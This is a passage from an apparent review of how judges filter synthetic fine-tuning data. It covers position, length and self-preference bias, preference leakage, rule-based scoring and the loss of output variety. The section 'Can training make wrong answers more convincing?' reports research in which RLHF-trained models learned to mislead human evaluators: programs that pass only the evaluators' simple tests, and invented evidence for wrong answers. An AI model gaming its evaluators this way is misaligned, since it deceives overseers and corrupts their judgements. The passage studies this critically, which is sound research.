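Purely random errors in judging would do little damage, but judges also make systematic errors, such as favouring long completions. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring completions from a huge pool may end up with long answers to the few kinds of prompt that invite them. In many tasks quality also has a ceiling, since a clear and correct answer to a sum can't be improved much. As selection from a large pool gets stricter, the bias can therefore keep growing after quality has stopped improving.

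The random baseline also gets stronger as the training set grows. If a skill appears in one record out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 39% chance of containing it, while a sample of 100,000 will contain about 50 examples. A filter that rejects most of these records can therefore look harmless in a small experiment, because the random sample probably lacks them too, but do worse than random selection in a large one.

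Finally, the two approaches choose more of the same records as the training set approaches the size of the pool. Any two selections of 90% of the pool must share at least eight-ninths of their records. This overlap limits how much a lenient filter can achieve, and it fits the weak results for the 39,000 Alpaca records.

Large-scale selection can still work. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) compares two training runs that started from the same model and used different selections of 512,000 examples from the same pool. For one run, the developers had the student answer a separate set of questions. A judge compared its answers with reference answers and, for each failure, described the missing skill and the kind of training data that might supply it. The developers used these descriptions to choose maths and code examples. This run averaged about 74.4 over eleven benchmarks, 1.5 points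 higher than the other. The largest gain was 4.8 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit constraints, although the selection had targeted maths and code.

This judge checked for gaps in the student's abilities, whereas ChatGPT in *AlpaGasus* rated each completion without reference to any student. A high-quality record can still teach a student nothing new. But the two runs don't isolate this effect, since they compare two complete selection procedures.

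Scoring a pool also uses money that could pay for more training. Chen and colleagues estimated that their filter reduced the cost of training the 7-billion-parameter model from $27.31 to $4.78. If each judgement cost a tenth of a cent, scoring Alpaca would cost $52, more than twice the saving. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated saving was $184, so one training run would recover the cost of scoring. A developer can also reuse the scores to train later models.

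### Repairing records instead of discarding them

A filter that rejects a bad completion usually discards the prompt too. The experts in the Alpaca audit rewrote about 2,300 of the deficient records, and Liu and colleagues put the new versions back into the dataset. This changed about 4% of the records but raised the student's win rates by an average of 8.4%. The team then trained a model on the before-and-after pairs and used it to revise the whole dataset. A student trained on the revised dataset beat other versions of Alpaca on all four of their test sets.

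He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FiNE*, measured filtering and rewriting separately. They worked with 49,000 Chinese records that GPT-4 had written and trained Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese base model. After a filtering step, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each remaining prompt and then chose between it and the original completion. In a third step, GPT-4 wrote harder and more varied prompts for the subjects where the data had become thin. The scores changed as follows:

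| Training data | AlignBench | HalluQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original dataset | 4.12 | 46.00 |
| After filtering | 4.40 | 46.67 |
| After filtering and rewriting | 4.51 | 52.00 |
| After all three steps | 4.85 | 53.56 |

AlignBench measures general helpfulness in Chinese, and HalluQA measures how often a model avoids making things up. Of HalluQA's 450 questions, filtering alone helped with three and rewriting with another 24. On AlignBench, filtering helped more than rewriting, and restoring variety helped most. The final dataset had about 15,000 records, less than a third of the original number.

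The AlignBench figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the same version of GPT-4 rewrote the completions and judged the students. Rewriting also adds new teacher text, so a gain may come from the quality of the rewriting model as much as from finding the faults. *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) avoids part of this problem by having the model under training filter and correct its own data, which rules out help from a stronger judge.

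### Why the best model need not be the best teacher

Better teacher models usually improve the trained model. *Self-Instruct* kept GPT-3's prompts, used text-davinci-003 to write new completions for all of them, and trained GPT-3 again. The new version outperformed the old one by 10%.

The relationship is much looser among capable teachers. Li and colleagues repeated their selection experiments with completions from either Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct alone. Across four students and three ways of choosing prompts, the average Arena-Hard score was 75.7 with the Llama teacher and 74.8 with the Qwen teacher, although the Llama model has more than five times as many parameters. The Qwen teacher produced the better student in three of the twelve comparisons. Choosing the highest-rated completion from all 19 models raised the average to 79.0, so matching the teacher to each prompt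 helped more than using the larger of these two for every prompt.

One explanation lies in the training loss. For completions sampled from a teacher $\pi_T$, the student's expected loss splits into two parts:

$$E_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part, the teacher's entropy, measures how unpredictable the teacher's completions are, and training the student doesn't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training reduces it, but a small student may not bring it close to zero if the teacher uses knowledge or reasoning that the student can't represent.

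A teacher model's test score measures how many problems it solves, but not how well a student model can learn from its solutions. Suppose a strong teacher solves 95% of problems but skips so many steps that the student learns to apply only half of its methods reliably. The student then solves about 48%. If a weaker teacher solves 85% but explains its steps well enough for the student to reliably apply 65% of its methods, the student solves about 55%.

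*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) cites earlier evidence that stronger teachers do not always produce better students, and reports an experiment in which a student outperformed its teacher. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, diagnosed only 15.5% of test cases correctly. To create the training data, the researchers gave it each patient's case with the true diagnosis and asked it to write reasoning that led to that diagnosis. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on this reasoning diagnosed 19.6% of test cases correctly without being shown the diagnoses, but only after the researchers removed a flaw that the method had introduced.

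### Which defects are worth filtering out?

The flaw was that the teacher sometimes wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" in its reasoning, because it was given the true diagnosis. A student trained on the raw text used the same phrase in 33.9% of its 2,000 test completions, although it was not given the true diagnosis. The disease it named was wrong in 89.1% of those cases, and when it was wrong, the student repeated it as its final diagnosis about three-quarters of the time.

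Singh and colleagues deleted these sentences from all 18,388 training records with a simple pattern search and trained a second student on what was left. The phrase appeared in only three of its 2,000 completions, and its accuracy was 19.6% compared with the first student's 17.2%. Grouping the test cases by what the first student had written shows where the difference came from:

| First student's completion | Cases | First student correct | Second student correct |
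|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No such phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Phrase with the right disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| Phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 2.7% | 10.6% |

The second student got about 48 more cases right in the last group and 19 more in the first, but 20 fewer in the middle one. The middle group may contain easier cases, so those losses don't prove that the deleted phrases were useful. The researchers trained only one student on each version of the data, so variation between training runs could also explain some of the difference. A basic keyword search that copied the diagnosis of the most similar training case scored 39.4%, twice the better student's score.

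A precise filter worked here because someone had identified the defect. A verifier that compared each final diagnosis with the known answer would probably have passed the faulty records, since the teacher had seen the answer before writing them. The phrase became a false claim only when the student used it without having seen the answer. The researchers also cut only the sentences with the defect, so the filter didn't reduce the number of cases or change the mix of diseases.

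General quality scores are harder to use well, because a single number can reflect several things at once. He et al. found that a model judging completions tends to give low scores to complex or unreasonable prompts, whose completions are more often inaccurate or unhelpful. A threshold then removes hard prompts along with bad completions. They replaced the single score with separate scores for the prompt's reasonableness, the prompt's difficulty and the completion's accuracy. They kept reasonable prompts with a difficulty score of at least 8 however inaccurate the completion was, because GPT-4 could repair it later. Easier prompts needed an accuracy score of at least 9. Maths examples were still scarce after this stage, with fewer than 1,000 compared with about 5,000 in other categories.

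Redundancy differs from other defects because a redundant record may be good on its own. *Cure-SFT* describes a method that first removes records that repeat what others cover. Teacher models then sort the rest into good, useless and repairable records, and correct the specific faults in the repairable ones. Student models trained on 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it, and the method also outperformed other selection and rewriting methods at several dataset sizes.

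The comparison with the full dataset is the less informative of the two, because extra records often add little. In *Self-Instruct*, the benefit of more data almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, and Li and colleagues saw only marginal gains beyond 1,000 records. Even a random tenth of such a dataset might train a model nearly as well as the whole.

Examples that repeat a prompt aren't necessarily redundant either. The 16 completions to each maths problem in OpenThoughts3 may solve it in different ways, and a developer who removes every repeated prompt would keep only one of them.

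## What do human and model judges get wrong?

Human and model judges tend to favour long, confident completions, and both approve wrong answers that look right. A model judge's choice can also depend on which of two completions comes first, and model judges tend to favour their own text and the text of students trained on it. Developers can correct some of these faults easily, but a judge that shares the teacher's preferences is much harder to correct.

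### Asking a judge and measuring agreement

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to ask a model for a judgement. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a prompt and two completions, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one completion. In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees a correct solution. Pairwise comparison can reveal smaller differences, but 16 completions to one prompt make 120 pairs, so large filters often use single-answer grading. Human judges, such as OpenAI's contractors, get similar requests.

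The usual measure of a judge's quality is agreement, the probability that two judges make the same choice on a random question. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. These are the results for the first question of each conversation:

| Judges | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
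| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

The last column is the basis for the common claim that a strong model judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. That column leaves out about a third of the comparisons, namely ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the completions swapped places. Agreement also rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. In rejection sampling the judge usually compares completions from a single teacher, so 70% is probably the better guide.

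High agreement doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because two judges with the same bias will agree when both are wrong. Models may also influence human votes. When Zheng and colleagues showed people a GPT-4 judgement that differed from their own, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some of these changes may have corrected mistakes, but a crowd worker who consults a model to save time could pass its preferences into labels that the developer believes are human.

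### Order and length

Researchers isolate position bias by showing a judge the same two completions in both orders. Zheng and colleagues used pairs of similar completions from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever completion came first. Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants reduced the share of cases in which it favoured the first completion from 75% to 11%.

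Model judges can change their choice when completions are shown in a different order, and it is harder for them to be consistent when the completions are similar. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that even with news summaries from different sources, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and the smallest Llama 2 chat model in 89%. The problem persists in newer models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that can also process images, found that a change of order affected some much more than others.

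*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes swapping the order as a relatively easy remedy. A developer can have each pair judged in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, but this doubles the number of judgements and leaves many pairs undecided. Llama 2 would have given a usable verdict on only 11% of the summary pairs. Randomising the order needs only one judgement per pair and balances the bias over a large dataset, though individual verdicts can still be wrong. Single-answer grading avoids the problem because the judge sees only one completion.

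Length is harder to isolate because a longer completion may contain more useful information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 completions with numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and inserted the reworded copy before the original, which made the completions longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded versions, and GPT-4 preferred two. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes another method, which compares a judge's error rates on longer and shorter texts.

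Stronger judges can still favour longer answers, even though GPT-4 did well on padded lists. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued for competing answers in 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer arguments higher. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* were affected more by length than by order. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests remedies on 375 controlled pairs, length bias varies between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may fail for another.

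*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough estimates from earlier work of 5–15% for position bias and 10–20% for length bias. These ranges are second-hand, so they can't replace testing the judge a developer plans to use.

Human judges may share model judges' bias towards longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the MT-Bench judgements and found a strong correlation between a completion's length and its win rate for both human and model judges. The longer completions may have been better, so this doesn't prove that either group was wrong.

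That uncertainty also limits length control, which tries to remove the effect of length from a judge's choices. If $P$ is the probability that a judge prefers completion A to completion B, a simple version assumes that

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (q_A-q_B)+\beta(\ell_A-\ell_B)$$

where $q$ is the quality the judge sees, $\ell$ is length and $\beta$ measures the preference for length. The developer estimates $\beta$ from many judgements and then sets the length term to zero. If $\beta$ is 0.5 per hundred words, an extra 200 words turn an even contest into a 73% chance of winning. Removing the term takes away the reward for padding, but also some of the reward for useful detail that needed the space. It doesn't correct a preference for headings or a confident tone.

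If nobody corrects it, a judge's preference for length makes the filtered training set wordier, even if the teacher's style stays the same.

### Confident wrong answers

People often approve flawed completions if the wording sounds confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) for this effect, and other work for similar effects of flattery and length.

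Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how badly human ratings can mislead a developer. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT completions, many from conversations users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' completions with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's completions as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

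On benchmarks of exam knowledge, coding and factual questions, however, training on this broad mix of conversations did not improve the base model and sometimes made it worse. In one example, the student copied the structure of ChatGPT's explanation of two reinforcement learning methods, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its claims about the methods were wrong. Crowd workers without technical knowledge could easily have missed the errors. The researchers had already removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

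The experiment reveals more about judges than about the limits of distillation. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained on about 6,000 synthetic examples resembling one factual benchmark, the student's score on that benchmark improved greatly. Training on the broad dataset taught the student ChatGPT's manner across many subjects, but the dataset didn't contain enough knowledge of any one of them.

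Replacing the crowd workers with a model wouldn't have exposed the problem, because GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also lists a confident tone among the things that model judges reward in wrong answers. In the debate study, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in its verdicts, while people who read the same transcripts were underconfident.

A reference answer can help a model judge grade questions that have a definite answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of completions for ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, which gave 20 judgements. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. It sometimes did this on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the completion it was grading misled it. Asking it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six. Having it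 solve the problem in a separate request, then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced them to three.

For such questions, a known answer or a verifier removes the reliance on the judge's own solution, though it leaves the explanation unchecked.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

If a judge makes predictable mistakes, training a model on its approval may teach the model to exploit them. Wen and colleagues tested this by training two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. They had people judge each model's completions from before and after training.

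In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens and the model's argument for its answer. The reward came from either a model trained on judgements of similar arguments or one trained on general user preferences. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

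Correctness barely changed, but the judgements did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong completions approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. The later programs were harder to read. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed an evaluator's first test. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

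A change like this would let many more wrong completions into a filtered dataset. Suppose half of the completions are correct and the judge approves 80% of the correct ones. If the share of wrong completions it approves rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of approved completions that are correct falls from 63% to 53%.

However, the training may have been unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had received passages so heavily shortened that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but had no sound way to check it.

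Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 and giving both the student and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original method had produced no gain. When they went back to the shortened passages, Llama 3.1 stayed close to random guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Both the missing text and the choice of model seem to have affected the original result.

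Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as part of the design, since human judges often can't check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. The original results still show that people with little time can become worse at spotting errors as completions become more persuasive, but they are much weaker evidence that normal training has this effect.

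Rejection sampling exploits a judge's weaknesses less than reinforcement learning does, because it only selects from responses the teacher already generates. Human judges would do better with more time, a complete source and tests they didn't write themselves.

### A judge's preference for its own text

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's completions had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and that Claude-v1's had a 25% higher win rate when Claude-v1 was the judge. They couldn't tell whether this was self-preference, because they had little data and the judges also favoured some other models.

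Panickssery and colleagues tested self-preference more directly. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then compared its own summary with another model's or a person's, and the researchers averaged its confidence over both orders of presentation. If two models each give their own summaries a 60% chance of being better than the other's, the figures add up to 120%, so the models can't both be right by the same standard of quality. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models, and each model favoured its own summaries most strongly over the human ones.

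The researchers also tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of the other sources with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries strengthened their self-preference roughly in proportion to how well they learned to do so. On one dataset, labelling the summaries with the wrong authors reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but on the other the labels made no clear difference. The researchers acknowledged that a correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove that one causes the other.

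A simpler explanation, from *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), is that model judges tend to treat text as good if they assign it a high probability, meaning that it resembles what they would have written. A judge could then favour its own style without recognising the text as its own. Later judges still have this bias. *MM-JudgeBias* found it among models that process images, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts its usual size at 10–25%.

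The standard remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one family only for judging, but warns that the bias may remain because different companies train on overlapping text.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a student trained on its completions, even though the student writes its own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this in pairs of models that acted as both teachers and judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's completions. They compared the students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions that reduces the influence of answer length.

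Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for teachers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

For example, if each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, each student's average win rate is 50%. The score is 20%, because it is a relative change and 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%.

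With GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. But with GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama rate answers similarly, so neither favours its own student much over the other's. If so, a judge from another company isn't necessarily independent. The score can't show whether this is true, because it compares two model judges with each other and not with human ratings.

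Li, Sun and colleagues went on to test other relations between the teacher and the judge, using GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students:

| How the teacher relates to the judge | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

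In the second and third rows, a Mistral student trained on the judge's completions became the teacher of another Mistral student. The judge still favoured this second student, so the judge's preferences had passed through two rounds of training. A developer who checks only the immediate teacher's name would miss this connection, which matters for public datasets because the teacher may have been trained on another model's text.

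When completions from people or other models were mixed in, the score fell roughly in line with the amount of the teacher's text that remained, with no clear safe threshold. The smallest students scored highest, possibly because they learned surface features more easily than difficult content. Maths questions produced the least leakage and subjective ones the most.

The judge's influence also depended heavily on the training method. The score was 23.6% when the student learned from the judge's text through SFT, but 5.2% when the two models only chose between pairs of completions and the student was trained on those choices as preference data.

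Preference leakage doesn't seem to happen because judges recognise their own students' completions. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked judges to identify those completions, they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The completions did carry traces of the teacher models, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart did so with 82.4% accuracy.

To find out which traces mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the completions without changing their meaning. In a version of the test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was rewritten, 9.8% when the format was rewritten and 11.2% when the wording was changed. Part of the effect remained after each rewrite, perhaps because one rewrite couldn't remove every stylistic trace.

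The last experiment compared remedies on pairs that people had already judged. It measured error bias, which is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 chose the completion by a student related to it when people preferred the other, minus the share in which it made the opposite mistake. Error bias was 17.8 without a remedy. Warning the judge in its prompt and paraphrasing the completions both made it slightly worse, while asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate held-out set worked best, reducing it to 7.3, though the judge still favoured related students.

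Leakage of this kind may also have inflated the gains in *FiNE*, where GPT-4 was both the rewriter and the judge.

### Panels and explicit rules

Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's error has a shared part with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and an individual part with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The average of $k$ judges has an error variance of

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}$$

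If half the variance in judges' errors is shared between them and half is independent, averaging a panel of three removes a third of the total, and even an unlimited panel removes only half. If all the models on a panel favour length, adding more like them only makes the panel prefer long completions more reliably. Choosing judges from different model families can reduce the shared error, but mixing people and models may not remove it, because they can have the same weaknesses.

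Another approach is to score each example against explicit rules instead of giving it one overall score. In *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the two. Five people scored 300 examples from each of four datasets. GPT-4 wrote 50 rules for the subject, and people checked them. A Llama 3 model then rated the examples, either with no rules or with sets drawn from those 50. On film reviews, the dataset reported in most detail, ratings based on even random sets of rules were generally closer to the human scores than a single overall rating was.

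Rules can also count the same thing several times. A judge may give similar scores for "detailed" and "thorough", so that averaging them rewards length twice. Li, Gao and colleagues measured this overlap from the correlations $C_{ij}$ between the scores for rules $i$ and $j$:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{r}\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2}$$

$\rho$ is 0 for ten unrelated rules and about 0.95 for ten rules that always give matching scores. Sets with more overlap tended to be less accurate, so the researchers used a sampling method that favours sets of rules with dissimilar scores.

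They then tested the ratings by training models. From a million examples of general web text they selected 20,000 for each subject, using several methods. The data wasn't synthetic instruction data, so the results may not carry over exactly. These are the average scores:

| Selection method | Film reviews | Medicine | Maths | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 43.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
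| No rules | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| Four fixed rules written by people | 47.7 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 43.1 |
| Ten selected rules | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

The ten selected rules did best in every subject, but the four general rules did worse than no rules. To improve the data, rules have to suit the task, and the judge has to be able to apply them. A model that can't spot a false claim may rate it as fully accurate.

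## Does training on filtered completions make answers more alike?

Assistants usually give less varied completions than their base models. SFT on teacher-written text and later training on preferences both reduce variety, although some of the lost variety was wrong answers. It is less clear how much filtering itself contributes, because experiments have mostly compared whole datasets, not the same teacher's text with and without filtering. If developers repeat the process, the effect on variety depends largely on whether each round keeps the older data.

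### Measuring variety

A model can give almost the same completion every time it gets a particular prompt. It can also reuse phrases and structures across different prompts, or give the same completions as other models. These problems can occur separately. For example, a model that produces only one joke about each of 1,000 subjects gives varied answers across prompts, but repeats itself when given the same prompt again.

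Researchers often measure variety within a prompt by embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ completions with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the average distance is

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}\big(1-\cos(v_a,v_b)\big)$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. This measure doesn't separate ideas from subject matter, so two texts on the same subject can score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared completions that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors likening time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was still 0.70–0.72.

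A common measure of variety across prompts is the distinct n-gram ratio, the number of different n-grams in a collection divided by the total number. It doesn't measure variety of ideas. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so their ratio is 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Time flows like a river" score higher, at 0.86, even though they share a metaphor. The ratio also tends to fall as a collection grows and common phrases recur, so a fair comparison needs collections of similar size.

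Embedding distance and counts of distinct n-grams can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. On a creative writing test, the final reasoning model's stories were more similar to each other than the base model's (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20), but their wording was more varied (an adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80).

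*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity between models by pooling 50 completions to each prompt from each of 25 models, picking out the 50 most similar, and counting how many models had written them. If every model had its own way of answering, the count would be 1. The average was about 8. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable. The count doesn't show why completions overlap, and nobody knows what it would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

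### How alike are current models?

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the likeliest tokens even more likely to be picked. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's completions to the same prompt was above 0.8.

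Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a social media page about success. The researchers suggested shared data sources and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes but didn't test either.

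Schaeffer and colleagues question how to read these numbers. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between completions for unrelated prompts, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that, even if people wrote them. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

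The effect is smaller but still present when measured against the stricter baseline of different ideas on the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded that level even with a sampling method designed to add variety, roughly two to three times the baseline share.

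In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original study's completions, from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%, with many other images each used a few times. In completions from 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. This is still extreme concentration, but the models do produce other metaphors, so a different prompt or selection rule could bring them out.

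People might favour rivers too, since the metaphor is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The part of *Artificial Hivemind* most relevant to filtered data may be its study of judges, which collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 completions. Scores from reward models and model judges tracked the average human rating less well among completions that people liked about equally, and also where people disagreed with one another. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring completion to a prompt discards any others that people like just as much.

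### A preference for the usual answer

Random errors by a judge would at least discard different alternatives each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the errors have a direction, because raters prefer typical text. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar material and find easily processed statements more believable. Zhang and colleagues write the reward that raters give as

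$$r=u(x,y)+\alpha\log p_0(y\mid x)+\text{noise}$$

where $u$ is the completion's real usefulness and $p_0$ is the probability that a base model gives it. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward a completion for being predictable.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated completions for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of completions to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more probable one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. Some of this preference may be justified, because the more probable of two equally correct completions may also be clearer.

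The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. With the reward above, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful completions, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. If its exponent, $1+\alpha/\beta$, is 2 and one joke is three times as probable as another under the base model, it becomes nine times as probable after training. The published estimates of $\alpha$ don't give a value for this exponent, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole completion.

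This derivation concerns reinforcement learning, but filtering data for SFT can have the same effect. If the judge's chance of accepting a completion is proportional to $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability of writing it, the accepted completions follow $p^{1+\alpha}$. If a teacher uses one idea half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the most common idea makes up 59% of the accepted data and the others 21% each. SFT would then train the student on this narrower distribution.

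### Which stage of training removes variety?

The Allen Institute published the Olmo 3 models after each training stage, which allows a rare comparison of the stages. The Think and Instruct versions go through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A third version, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

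Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 completions per prompt from each 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks and left out the reasoning that Think writes before its answer. These are the average changes in embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
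| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came from imitating teachers. That left little for DPO to remove, so its small effect on Think doesn't show that preference training is harmless. Instruct had more variety before DPO, which reduced it by 23 points.

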